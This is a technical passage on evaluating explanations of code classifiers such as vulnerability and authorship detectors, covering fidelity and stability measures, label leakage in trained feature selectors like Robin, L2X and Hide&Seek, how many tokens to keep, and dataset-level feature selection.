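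Every explainer selected k = 10 features. Li and colleagues measured fidelity as how often the label predicted from those ten features matched the classifier's label for the full program. They measured it once with the original classifier predicting the label from the ten features, and once with a new approximator trained for each explainer on its selections.

| Explainer | Original classifier: authorship | Original classifier: exercise | Trained approximator: authorship | Trained approximator: exercise |
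|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.96% | 10.29% | 2.45% | 9.23% |
| LIME | 0.49% | 7.98% | 3.43% | 10.67% |
| LEMNA | 0.49% | 5.48% | 1.96% | 8.27% |
| Zou and colleagues | 33.33% | 18.75% | 69.60% | 31.63% |
| Robin | 13.73% | 20.67% | 92.65% | 83.65% |

LEMNA did worse than random choice on all four figures, and LIME did worse whenever the original classifier took the features as input. The authorship results mean little because Li and colleagues used eight-fold cross-validation on 1,632 programs, so each test fold has 204 programs, of which 0.49% is one program and 1.96% is four. The gap on the exercise classifier is harder to dismiss, and Li and colleagues attribute it to the complex decision boundaries of classifiers with many labels. LIME may also do worse because it gives most weight to samples that have lost few features, while this test removes at least 95% of the features.

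The explainers also differed in stability and speed. Li and colleagues measured stability as the average Jaccard similarity between the tokens selected for a program and those selected for its restyled variants.

| Explainer | Authorship: stability | Exercise: stability | Authorship: seconds per program | Exercise: seconds per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
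| LIME | 0.06 | 0.10 | 62 | 111 |
| LEMNA | 0.02 | 0.05 | 17 | 44 |
| Zou and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.39 | 166 | 243 |
| Robin | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.002 | 0.4 |

A stability of 0.93 means that two lists of ten features usually share nine or all ten, and 0.53 means they share about seven. Li and colleagues report that Robin was on average 15.87 times as stable as the other explainers. That average covers six ratios, including 59 against LEMNA on authorship, and 2.5 and 1.4 against Zou and colleagues' method.

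L_diff and mixup, the parts of Robin designed for stability, contributed little to it. Removing them lowered stability only from 0.93 to 0.91 on authorship and from 0.53 to 0.49 on exercises. Most of Robin's stability probably comes from using one network trained on the whole dataset, which is less likely than a separate search for each program to overfit to that program's peculiarities. The high figure for authorship also depended on the classifier. When Li and colleagues replaced the classifier's recurrent layers with convolutional ones, Robin's stability was 0.49. With plain feed-forward layers it was 0.33, close to the 0.31 for Zou and colleagues' method.

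High stability is also easy to achieve without a good explanation, since a selector that always returned the first ten features would score 1. Robin's value therefore depends on its fidelity, and the two measures of fidelity give conflicting results.

### What the gap in Robin's fidelity could mean

On the authorship task, the original classifier reproduces its label in 13.73% of cases when given only Robin's ten features, while the trained approximator reproduces it in 92.65%. Li and colleagues introduced approximators because they expected a classifier trained on complete programs to be unreliable when most features are missing. By this account, the ten features identify the author, and the original classifier scores low only because an input with 790 of its 800 features blank is unlike the programs it was trained on.

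Leakage would produce the same gap. A selector with k = 1 could keep the first token of every program that a vulnerability detector flags and the second token of every other program. If the programs begin with `char data[100];`, it would keep `char` for flagged programs and `data` for the rest. The approximator would learn that a token in position 1 means "vulnerable" and a token in position 2 means "not vulnerable". It would then predict the detector's label perfectly from tokens that have nothing to do with the decision. The original detector hasn't learned this encoding, so it can't use it.

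L2X's objective does not rule this out. In the formula, the approximator predicts from the content of the chosen tokens, but in practice it also sees where the blanks are. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved that for a jointly trained pair of networks, the best solution under a penalty like INVASE's keeps at most one feature per input if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels. Both of Robin's classifiers have enough features, with 800 for 204 authors and 200 for 104 exercises.

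Jethani and colleagues also showed leakage in a trained network. They had L2X choose a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its approximator recognised 96.0% of the digits. They gave the same pixels to an independent evaluator, EVAL-X, which had been trained on random selections of pixels and so could not have learned which digit L2X's choice of pixel signalled. Its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

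Training a new approximator on an explainer's selections, as Li and colleagues did, does not guard against leakage. Jethani and colleagues point out that such a network can learn the explainer's encoding from the selections, even if the network played no part in creating that encoding.

Robin's second approximator should make leakage less likely. If the selector keeps position 1 for alarms and position 2 otherwise, the second approximator can also infer the decision from the gap in the remaining tokens, and the selector is penalized for that. Liang and colleagues found that this mechanism made a large difference on film reviews. Without it, a trained approximator recovered the label from ten words in 99.3% of cases, but the original network did so in only 78.3%. With it, the figures were 98.7% and 98.5%.

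But the mechanism only discourages leakage, and it may have less effect on Robin's authorship classifier. The second approximator can probably identify the author from the 790 leftover features whatever the selector does, so using a code would add little to the selector's loss.

Other results are just as ambiguous:

- Zou and colleagues' method has a gap on authorship too (33.33% and 69.60%), although it trains no selector. This fits the out-of-distribution explanation, but its search depends on the classifier's output, so its choices may also contain patterns that a new approximator can learn.
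- With feed-forward layers in the authorship classifier, Robin's figures were 63.24% and 97.06%. That classifier may cope better with blanks, or the selector trained for it may leak less.
- In one example, TBCNN correctly labeled a program that counts the factors of a number, and Robin's top five features related to remainder, division and counting. These are sensible choices, but they come from a single example on the other classifier.

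The reported figures are therefore consistent with both explanations. An evaluator like EVAL-X could distinguish between them if it were trained on selections of the right size. Jethani and colleagues keep each feature with a probability of one half, which would leave about 400 of the 800 authorship features, so a selection of ten would be out of distribution for the evaluator too. Li and colleagues trained an approximator on random selections of ten for their baseline, and testing it on Robin's selections would come close to the required test. A result near 92.65% would show that the features themselves identify the author. A low result would suggest leakage, but it could also mean that the approximator learned too little because it was trained mostly on uninformative features.

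### Scoring the selector with an independent network

The evaluator can also be used in training. In REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' explainer, the selector is trained to choose features that help the approximator predict the label. The approximator is trained only on random selections, so it cannot learn to infer the label from which features the selector picks. On the digits, REAL-X's approximator reached 93.8%, and EVAL-X reached 86.7% on the same pixels. INVASE's approximator reached 93.1%, but EVAL-X reached only 50.3% on the pixels INVASE selected.

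Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, score the selections with the original classifier instead of an approximator. Their selector learns to find the parts of an image whose removal makes the classifier's label least likely. The classifier's weights stay fixed, so it cannot learn a code in which the selector's choices signal the label. On images of the digits 3 and 8, four patches chosen this way preserved the label in 95.3% of cases, compared with 94.2% for L2X. But the selector learns from the classifier's outputs on out-of-distribution inputs, so it might learn to exploit those outputs on code with missing tokens.

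### A formal definition of leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, define leakage by what an observer can infer from the fact that a selector made a particular choice. A selector is free of leakage if both of these equations hold for every possible selection S:

```
label:     P(y | x_S)      = P(y | x_S, the selector chose S)
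features:  P(x_rest | x_S) = P(x_rest | x_S, the selector chose S)
```

Knowing how the tokens were chosen must not reveal anything about the label or the hidden tokens that the visible tokens don't already reveal. The smallest example has two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a label equal to their sum.

| Features | Label | What the selector leaves visible |
|---|---|---|
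| 1, 1 | 2 | 1, blank |
| 0, 1 | 1 | blank, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | blank, 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | blank, blank |

If the first feature is visible and equals 1, the label could be 1 or 2 from that value alone. But the selector shows the first feature only when both features are 1, so anyone who knows this rule can tell that the label is 2. All four patterns are different, so an approximator can predict every label correctly from three of the eight feature values.

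Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has no leakage if and only if the probability of choosing a set of features S depends only on the values of the features in S. This condition is so strict that if features can take any combination of values and the selector may keep only one, its choice of position cannot depend on the input.

Their own method, SUWR, meets the condition by uncovering features step by step. It makes the first choice without using any of the input, bases each later choice only on the features already uncovered, and never hides a feature it has uncovered. They compared it with other selectors on a problem with ten binary features, for which they could closely approximate the best accuracy possible without leakage. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all exceeded that accuracy, so they must leak, while SUWR did not exceed it.

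REAL-X's failure shows that training the approximator independently is not enough. The selector still reads the whole input, so it can learn to select whichever features happen to lead the approximator to the right label. The same could happen with any explainer that searches for tokens that preserve a prediction.

However, the condition may be stricter than necessary for explaining an existing detector. Suppose a detector flags code only if it contains `vfprintf`, and an explainer returns `vfprintf` if it is present and a semicolon otherwise. The semicolon reveals that `vfprintf` is absent, which counts as leakage, but it doesn't mislead a reader who knows the convention. The danger is in treating a high score as evidence that the tokens themselves matter when the score also rewards such hints.

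### Hide&Seek: random values instead of blanks

The pattern of blanks can act as a code only if the approximator can recognise the blanks. In *Explainability as statistical inference*, Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023) put L2X, INVASE and REAL-X into one statistical framework and identified a common weakness in how they fill in removed features. They found that filling each gap with several random, plausible values led to more reasonable selections than using a constant such as zero.

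Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, build random replacement into the training of the selector. Their selector, Hide, gives each feature j a number m(j) between 0 and 1. The second network, Seek, predicts the label from a mixture:

```
z(j) = m(j) · x(j) + (1 − m(j)) · r(j)
```

Here r(j) is a random value of the same feature from the data. The mixture leaves a feature unchanged when m(j) = 1 and replaces it with r(j) when m(j) = 0. Because the mixture is smooth, both networks can train together without Gumbel noise or reinforcement learning. The training loss is the prediction error plus a penalty on the average size of m. The weight of this penalty starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time, so the networks learn to predict before they learn to select fewer features.

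The two-feature example shows why this helps. If a random 0 or 1 fills each blank, the approximator can no longer identify which value is original. With the same selector, its best possible accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, the same as always outputting 1.

Ellinson and colleagues argue that drawing each replacement from the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones makes leakage impossible, because the result looks like ordinary data. This holds for a fixed selection, but a selector that reads the whole input can still shift the distribution. In the example, the pair 1, 1 reaches the approximator 31.25% of the time instead of 25%. Hide&Seek can therefore still leak by Oosterhuis and colleagues' definition, but its approximator has much less to exploit.

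The main test for leakage by Ellinson and colleagues uses a switch feature, whose sign determines which other features affect the label. A selector that leaks can hide this feature whenever it is positive, so that a blank indicates a positive value. They prove that such a selector can hide the feature at least half of the time without losing accuracy. In their experiments, INVASE selected the switch feature in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. Hide&Seek and REAL-X both had a median of 100%. Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X as free of leakage, but this test detects only one form of leakage, so REAL-X's result is compatible with the broader finding of Oosterhuis and colleagues.

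On the three artificial datasets with a switch feature, Hide&Seek found 97% to 99% of the important features, compared with 83% to 90% for INVASE. Only 3% to 4% of Hide&Seek's selections were wrong. Training Hide&Seek and explaining 10,000 inputs took five seconds, compared with three seconds for L2X, 76 seconds for REAL-X and almost 79 minutes for INVASE. Results were weaker on real credit-card records with artificial labels, where many features are closely correlated. With a switch feature, Hide&Seek found 87% to 96% of the important features, but 28% to 39% of its selections were wrong.

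Neither Robin nor Hide&Seek has results for the large models now used to process code. Li and colleagues did not test Robin on transformers such as CodeBERT or on graph networks. Ellinson and colleagues tested Hide&Seek on tables of numbers, images of digits and gene data.

Source code would be a harder test of random replacement. Hide&Seek draws each replacement independently of the other features, so `fgets(data, 100, stdin)` might become `fgets ; data return 100 , stdin )`. A network can easily learn to spot tokens that break the syntax, and those tokens could then serve the same purpose as blanks. Ellinson and colleagues found no such effect in numerical data with correlations of up to 0.9, but the rules of a programming language are much stricter than a correlation. A language model trained on code could generate replacements that fit the context, though doing so at every training step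 would take far more computation.

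## How many tokens to keep

L2X and Robin need a value for k, the number of tokens to keep, before training starts, and Li and colleagues used ten for every program. LIME and other methods that rank tokens let the user cut the list off anywhere. A shorter list is easier to read but usually accounts for less of the decision. Measuring fidelity at several values of k shows how much less, though the result depends on the fidelity measure.

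### What each fidelity measure rewards

Four measures cover most of the experiments on code. S is the set of k selected tokens, and M is the probability of the label that the classifier gave the full input:

```
comprehensiveness = M(x) − M(x without S)
sufficiency       = M(x) − M(S alone)
label survival    = share of inputs that keep their label without S
label agreement   = share of inputs that keep their label with S alone
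```

High comprehensiveness is good, because removing important tokens should lower the output. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because the selected tokens alone should keep the output close to its original value. Label survival should be low and label agreement high.

These measures can rank the same two lists differently. Suppose a detector returns 0.6 for code that reads user input through `fgets` or `scanf`, 0.9 if the code also calls `vfprintf`, and 0.1 for everything else. A function contains all three names, and the explanation is limited to one token.

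| Token selected | Output without it | Output with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `fgets` | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| `vfprintf` | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Comprehensiveness favours `vfprintf` and sufficiency favours `fgets`. Label survival doesn't separate them, because the function stays above the threshold of 0.5 after either deletion.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals are possible between any two of three common measures, including these two. They argue that neither ranking has to be wrong. A bare list of tokens can be read as a claim of necessity or of sufficiency, so the choice of which claim to test should depend on the purpose of the explanation. Comprehensiveness is more useful to a developer who wants to know which code to change to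 clear an alarm, while sufficiency is more useful to someone who wants to know how little code can set one off.

Some studies also ignore whether a deletion raises or lowers the output. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) defines comprehensiveness as an absolute difference, which does not distinguish positive tokens from negative ones. A deletion that raises the output from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as much as one that lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4.

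### How concentrated the scores are

Warnecke and colleagues measured the length of explanations without choosing a k. Their descriptive sparsity is based on how many importance scores lie close to zero. They scale the scores of an input to the range from −1 to 1, make a histogram h of them, and compute the "mass around zero":

```
MAZ(r) = ∫ h(s) ds,   s from −r to r
```

MAZ(r) is the share of tokens whose scaled score lies between −r and r. If three of 50 tokens have scores outside the range from −0.2 to 0.2, MAZ(0.2) is 47/50, or 0.94. If 30 tokens have scores outside that range, MAZ(0.2) is 0.40. The area under the MAZ(r) curve from r = 0 to r = 1 summarises the result, and a larger area means a sparser explanation.

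Their measure of fidelity, descriptive accuracy, is M(x without S), so it is comprehensiveness without the subtraction. They removed the highest-ranked tokens step by step and again took the area under the curve, where a smaller area is better. The results for VulDeePecker were:

| Explainer | Descriptive accuracy (lower is better) | Descriptive sparsity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.571 | 0.745 |
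| Integrated gradients | 0.574 | 0.839 |
| LRP | 0.625 | 0.827 |
| LEMNA | 0.764 | 0.416 |
| Gradients | 0.856 | 0.816 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.869 | 0.813 |

Kernel SHAP and plain gradients concentrated their scores on a few tokens, but removing those tokens had little effect on the detector. LIME and integrated gradients were almost equally accurate, but integrated gradients was sparser. Warnecke and colleagues attribute LEMNA's low sparsity to the fused lasso, which gives neighbouring tokens similar scores.

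The scaling step makes sparsity sensitive to a single large score. If one token scores 0.90 and ten others score 0.15 each, scaling puts the ten at 0.17. A cut-off of 0.2 then leaves only one token in the explanation, even though the other ten have a larger total score. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists two ways to measure size, which are counting the features above a relevance threshold and combining many thresholds into a curve. The curve avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but the analyst still has to decide how many tokens to read.

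### Fidelity with one, three, five and seven tokens

In *Beyond Fidelity*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured how fidelity grows with k for several vulnerability detectors. Three read code as a sequence of tokens: VulDeePecker, SySeVR and TokenLSTM, a recurrent network that reads whole functions. The researchers explained these with LIME, SHAP, gradient times input, LRP and DeepLift, a relative of LRP that measures contributions against a reference input. They tested five explainers on four other detectors, which read graphs of the code.

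Cheng and colleagues used code from two sources. One was SARD, NIST's collection of test programs, most of them written to a pattern, from which they used six types of weakness. The other was the Fan dataset, which has more than 10,000 vulnerable functions from real open-source projects, with their fixes. Most detectors scored above 90% on SARD in F1, which combines precision and recall, but did much worse on Fan.

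Cheng and colleagues explained only vulnerable samples that the detector had correctly flagged. They altered the k highest-ranked tokens and averaged the fall in the probability of "vulnerable", so the measure they call fidelity is average comprehensiveness. As a baseline, they altered k random tokens, five times per sample. Each cell below gives the fall for k = 1, 3, 5 and 7. The first table shows results for SARD, averaged over the six types of weakness.

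| Explainer | TokenLSTM | SySeVR | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.44, 0.56, 0.62, 0.65 | 0.59, 0.73, 0.81, 0.86 | 0.42, 0.56, 0.63, 0.65 |
| SHAP | 0.41, 0.51, 0.55, 0.57 | 0.44, 0.54, 0.62, 0.64 | 0.35, 0.46, 0.52, 0.55 |
| Gradient times input | 0.41, 0.54, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.41, 0.54, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.40, 0.53, 0.59, 0.62 |
| LRP | 0.43, 0.56, 0.64, 0.67 | 0.44, 0.56, 0.64, 0.69 | 0.40, 0.54, 0.61, 0.64 |
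| DeepLift | 0.29, 0.33, 0.37, 0.38 | 0.31, 0.35, 0.39, 0.42 | 0.23, 0.35, 0.41, 0.46 |
| Random | 0.01, 0.04, 0.06, 0.10 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.09, 0.13 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.09, 0.12 |

On the real functions in Fan, the falls were much smaller:

| Explainer | TokenLSTM | SySeVR | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.08, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 | 0.16, 0.19, 0.21, 0.22 | 0.22, 0.31, 0.36, 0.39 |
| SHAP | 0.08, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15 | 0.11, 0.15, 0.15, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.21, 0.24, 0.27 |
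| Gradient times input | 0.07, 0.10, 0.13, 0.15 | 0.06, 0.08, 0.08, 0.09 | 0.15, 0.21, 0.24, 0.27 |
| LRP | 0.08, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 | 0.07, 0.10, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.16, 0.24, 0.27, 0.29 |
| DeepLift | 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.11 | 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.14, 0.19, 0.22, 0.24 |
| Random | 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |

For SySeVR on SARD, later tokens on LIME's list lower the probability much less than the first. The first token lowers it by 0.59, the next two by 0.07 each, the two after that by 0.04 each, and the last two by 0.025 each. Going from five to seven random tokens lowers it by a further 0.02 per token, so the sixth and seventh tokens on LIME's list have hardly more effect than random ones.

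Some of this flattening is a ceiling effect. A probability can't fall by more than its starting value, so after an average fall of 0.81, at most 0.19 is left to lose on average. A token may carry evidence and still add little to the fall because the tokens before it have already brought the output close to zero.

The choice of k can also change which explainer looks best. For TokenLSTM on SARD, LIME scores highest with one token, at 0.44, compared with 0.41 for gradient times input. With five tokens, gradient times input scores 0.63 and LIME 0.62, and LRP scores higher than both. These gaps are small, but a study that reports only one k can't show whether its ranking holds for other values.

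### What a low, flat curve can mean

On Fan, LIME's curve for SySeVR starts at 0.16 and reaches only 0.22. It has much the same shape as the SARD curve, since the first token accounts for about 70% of the seven-token fall in both. There are several possible reasons why the two curves differ in height.

The detector may have started from a lower probability, but that can't fully explain why the fall was only 0.22. Every explained sample was an alarm, so with a threshold of 0.5 its starting probability was at least 0.5, and the fall was at most 44% of the starting value.

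The explainer may also have missed the tokens that mattered, and a single better list is enough to show this. For SySeVR on Fan, gradient times input reaches 0.09 with seven tokens and LIME reaches 0.22, so the gradient method's curve is low partly because it missed important tokens. LIME's curve could be too low for the same reason, and a search over combinations, such as the one by Zou and colleagues, might find a larger fall.

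Another possibility is that the detector relies on many tokens at once or on tokens that can replace each other. Real functions are longer and more varied than test programs, and a function with ten risky calls may stay flagged after losing seven of them. In that case, no short list has high comprehensiveness, and an accurate explanation is either a long list or a statement that the evidence is spread out.

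Finally, the output may depend very little on the code. Results for the graph detectors suggest that this happens. Cheng and colleagues also tested these detectors by keeping only the k selected nodes and blanking the others. On Fan, keeping random nodes left the probability close to its original value, and removing random nodes barely changed it either. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the high scores for keeping nodes were artificially inflated, and they base most of their discussion on removal. If a detector classifies nearly empty code as vulnerable, almost any list of tokens is sufficient, but none is informative. Running the detector on an empty input is a simple way to check for this.

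A longer list sometimes has lower fidelity. SHAP's fidelity for SySeVR on Fan drops from 0.15 with five tokens to 0.14 with seven. One or both of the added tokens may have been negative.

### Labels that survive, and lists that survive rewriting

Zou and colleagues deleted the one to five tokens that each explainer ranked highest and counted how often the detector kept its original label, rather than averaging probabilities. After five deletions, the detector kept its label in 29.4% of cases with their method, compared with an average of 53.7% for the other methods. As noted earlier, a deletion test favours their method, and the best of the other methods came closer to its result than their average did.

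Results in labels and results in probabilities are only loosely comparable. With five tokens, LIME lowered SySeVR's output probability on SARD by 0.81 on average. A sample that kept its label still had a probability of at least 0.5, so its probability fell by at most 0.5. For all other samples, the fall was at most 1. If a share p of the samples kept their labels, the average fall can't exceed 1 − 0.5p, so p was at most 38%. The same calculation gives no limit for LIME's average fall of 0.21 on Fan. Nearly all the labels may have stayed the same, or many may have flipped after small falls from just above the threshold.

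Longer lists are also slightly less stable. Li and colleagues varied k for Robin on the authorship classifier and compared the features selected for each program with those selected for its restyled variants.

| k | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability (Jaccard similarity) | 0.9275 | 0.9129 | 0.8962 | 0.8939 | 0.8835 |

At k = 50, two lists still share about 47 features. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the added features, which contribute less and are therefore harder for the selector to identify. Chance alone would raise the overlap, because two random lists of 50 out of 800 features share a larger fraction of their features than two random lists of ten. The decline is small for this selector, which was already very stable, so it gives little reason to prefer ten tokens to twenty. The overlap could fall more for an explainer that ranks features less consistently.

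### Code with holes in it

All of these measures run the classifier on altered code, which may be out of distribution. Deleting the constant from `fgets(data, 100, stdin)` leaves `fgets(data, , stdin)`, and the probability may fall because of the two consecutive commas rather than the missing `100`.

The random baseline only partly controls for the effect of the holes themselves. Altering seven random tokens lowered the outputs by 0.10 to 0.13 on SARD and by 0.01 on Fan, so holes alone do not explain a fall of 0.86. But random selection often picks a bracket or a comma, and a function missing its library call may be a more unusual input for the detector than one missing a comma. The baseline can therefore understate the effect of the holes that an explainer makes.

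Keeping only k tokens is a much harsher test than removing them. If SySeVR receives seven tokens in its 500 positions, the other 493 are blank. Bassan and colleagues show that the result then depends heavily on what fills the gaps. In images of handwritten digits, the explainer Anchors selected about 9% of the pixels. With those pixels fixed, the label stayed the same in 98% of cases under small adversarial changes to the rest, in 91% with random values and in only 16% with zeros. In film reviews, the label stayed the same in 89% of cases with random words in the gaps, compared with the 40% given earlier for mask tokens. The selected pixels and words were the same each time, so a fidelity figure means little unless the study states how it filled the gaps.

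The problem also affects comparisons between classifiers. Some studies apply one explainer to two models and call the model with the higher fidelity more interpretable. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) found that text transformers react to repeated masking in ways specific to each model, which undermines such comparisons. LIME's fidelity scores of 0.86 for SySeVR and 0.65 for VulDeePecker are therefore poor evidence that SySeVR's decisions are easier to explain, since SySeVR may just be more sensitive to altered code.

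### Four remedies and their costs

One remedy is to retrain or fine-tune the classifier on code with the holes, as Zou and colleagues did. Li and colleagues used retraining to check how much the holes distort a test. They removed the features that an explainer ranked lowest, then compared how often the original classifier and a retrained one still gave the original label. When they removed 500 of the authorship classifier's 800 features by LEMNA's ranking, their rates differed by 36 percentage points. Averaged over seven amounts of removal, the difference was 14 points for LEMNA and 10 for both Robin and a random ranking. Random removal also produces a gap, so part of the gap is unrelated to the explainer.

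Retraining takes a lot of compute because each combination of explainer and k removes different tokens, so each combination needs its own retrained model. Applying it to Cheng and colleagues' sequence detectors, with five explainers and four values of k, would require training 20 more copies of each detector on each dataset.

An approximator like Robin's also needs one extra network for each combination of explainer and k if each network is to receive the right kind of input. It does not change the original classifier, but it is vulnerable to leakage.

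Type-preserving replacement needs no training. It might change `fgets(data, 100, stdin)` to `fgets(data, 50, stdin)`, which still compiles. But one replacement may be unrepresentative, and averaging over 20 takes 20 runs, while a deletion takes one. Replacement can also change what the program does. If `data` has room for 100 characters, `fgets(data, 200, stdin)` introduces a buffer overflow, so a higher output from a detector would be correct.

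The remaining option is to train the classifier on masked inputs from the start. Hase and colleagues did this for text classifiers, as described earlier, and it greatly reduced how far a search could lower the models' confidence. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) tested whether such training makes masked text familiar to the model. It masked the words that various explainers ranked highest and applied a statistical test for out-of-distribution inputs. The masked texts were consistently in distribution only for models whose fine-tuning had included masking, although the test can only show that an input is out of distribution and cannot prove that it is in distribution.

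Masked training takes less computation than retraining for each list, since one trained model works for all explainers and all values of k. However, it has to happen before anyone asks for an explanation, and it changes the classifier. Bassan and colleagues point out that random masking gives no guidance on which features to hide or how many, and that it may hide critical ones and impair accuracy. For a vulnerability detector, the mask may cover the flaw itself while the label remains "vulnerable", which teaches the detector to raise alarms without evidence.

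*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* moves masking into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, was trained to fill in masked tokens, so it learned to treat a mask as "no information at this position". It came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that had used two to 16 times as much computation. Steerling-8B generates text, and fine-tuning it into a vulnerability detector would probably need to include masking too, so that masked code still resembles the training data.

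### Rules for setting k

The simplest rule is to keep a fixed number of tokens, based on how many a reader can examine. Ten is a convention more than a measured limit. Warnecke and colleagues compared top-ten lists because they regard an expert examining ten features as a typical use, but they did not test how many features analysts can handle. In the L2X experiment, people could usually predict a classifier's output on a film review from ten words, but the experiment tested only that length, and ten words of a review are easier to interpret than ten tokens of C.

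A budget must also specify what it counts. Three pairs of phrases cover more tokens than three single tokens, so an explainer that returns pairs has an advantage in any deletion test if each explainer keeps its top three results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) corrects for this by counting the distinct tokens in the top phrase pairs for each input and lengthening the other explainers' lists until they cover the same number.

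A fixed budget can keep one token and drop another that is nearly as important. This matters in credit decisions, a legal setting that Shanklin and colleagues discuss. US lenders who refuse credit must state their principal reasons, and under official guidance they may not leave any out. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed naming the k factors with the largest Shapley contributions. If four factors contribute 0.30, 0.28, 0.27 and 0.26, a notice with three reasons omits one that mattered almost as much as the others.

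The explainer can instead use a fidelity threshold, adding tokens until the classifier's output has fallen by a set amount, such as 0.7. The threshold should be absolute, because even a small fall can meet a relative one. LIME would need five tokens for SySeVR on both SARD and Fan to reach 90% of the fall that seven tokens produce, but those five tokens lower the output by 0.81 on SARD and by only 0.21 on Fan.

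When one label is much more common than the other, an empty explanation can also meet a sufficiency threshold. Anchors looks for a small set of features that preserves the label with high probability while the others vary. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) tested it on classifiers that may decline to decide. On a very unbalanced set of credit-card data, Anchors' explanations averaged 0.19 features, so at least 81% of them were empty. The common label was likely enough to reach the threshold without any features. Likewise, if a detector labels 97% of all altered functions "not vulnerable", an empty list would pass a 95% threshold. The paper's own method finds the smallest set of features that guarantees the label in every case, but it works only for linear models and its lists are longer.

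A diminishing-returns rule stops when the next token adds too little. This suits smooth curves like LIME's on SARD, but it fails when tokens matter only together. The output of the either-or detector from the earlier sections falls by 0.8 only once both names are gone, so the rule would stop before selecting any tokens.

A penalty per token avoids this by comparing whole lists. The explainer chooses the k that maximises

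```
fall(k) − λ·k
```

where λ is the fall that one more token has to justify. With λ = 0.05, LIME's lists for SySeVR on SARD score 0.54, 0.58, 0.56 and 0.51 for one, three, five and seven tokens, so three is best. With λ = 0.03, five is best. INVASE and SST build penalties of this kind into training, and Bassan and colleagues found the expected trade-off on images of digits: a larger penalty gave smaller sets that preserved the label less often. The penalty has no natural value, so it moves the decision from k to λ.

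The rules give different lengths for the same evidence. The first two columns use LIME's average results for SySeVR, which exist only for k = 1, 3, 5 and 7.

| Rule | SARD | Fan | Either-or detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of five | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fall of at least 0.7 | 3 | more than 7 | 2 |
| Stop when a token adds less than 0.05 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty of 0.05 per token | 3 | 1 | 2 |

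For Fan, the penalty and the stopping rule both return one token, which lowers the output by only 0.16. The list is short because no other token would have lowered the output enough to be worth adding. A tool that uses either rule should therefore show the drop in output next to the tokens, because an analyst may otherwise assume that a short list means the decision was simple.

Averages like these are useful for comparing explainers, but not for deciding how many tokens to list for a particular program. An average fall of 0.59 with one token could mean that every program's output falls by 0.59, or that a single token decides the verdict in about six programs out of ten and has no effect in the rest. In the second case, one token is enough for most alarms, but the others need a longer list, and the average doesn't show how long it should be.

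## Why the tokens must be chosen for each input

Averages over a dataset can hide both how many tokens matter in a particular program and which ones. Feature selection, which is much older than the explainers described so far, relies entirely on such averages. It picks the most useful words for a whole dataset using little more than counting.

### Ranking words over a whole dataset

The textbook chapter *Feature selection* (2008) describes the basic procedure for sorting documents into classes. A program computes a utility score for each word in the vocabulary, keeps the k words with the highest scores and discards the rest. Two common scores are chi-squared and information gain, which is another name for the mutual information that L2X maximises. Both start from a table of counts. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 functions, and 100 of them call `strcpy`, which copies text in C:

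| | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls `strcpy` | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Does not call `strcpy` | 140 | 760 | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Chi-squared measures how far these counts are from the ones to expect if the word and the label were independent. A fifth of all functions are vulnerable, so about 20 of the 100 functions with `strcpy` should be vulnerable by chance, and the table has 60. All four cells differ from their expected counts by 40:

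```
χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected
   = 40²/20 + 40²/80 + 40²/180 + 40²/720  ≈  111
```

According to *Chi-square feature selection*, a page of the same textbook, the value for a word that is independent of the label exceeds 10.83 only once in a thousand cases. So `strcpy` is clearly linked to the label.

Information gain measures how much the word reduces uncertainty about the label. If a share p of some functions is vulnerable, the uncertainty is H = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) bits. This is 0.722 for the whole dataset, 0.971 for the functions with `strcpy` and 0.624 for those without:

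```
gain = 0.722 − (0.1 · 0.971 + 0.9 · 0.624)  ≈  0.064 bits
```

A semicolon that occurs in every function scores 0 on both measures.

Feature selection reduces the computation needed to train a bag-of-tokens classifier, because it leaves fewer dimensions. It can also make the classifier more accurate by removing words that are linked to a label only by chance. *Feature selection* gives the example of the rare word "arachnocentric", which occurs only in training articles about China. A classifier may then assign any new article containing that word to China. An unusual variable name could mislead a vulnerability detector in the same way.

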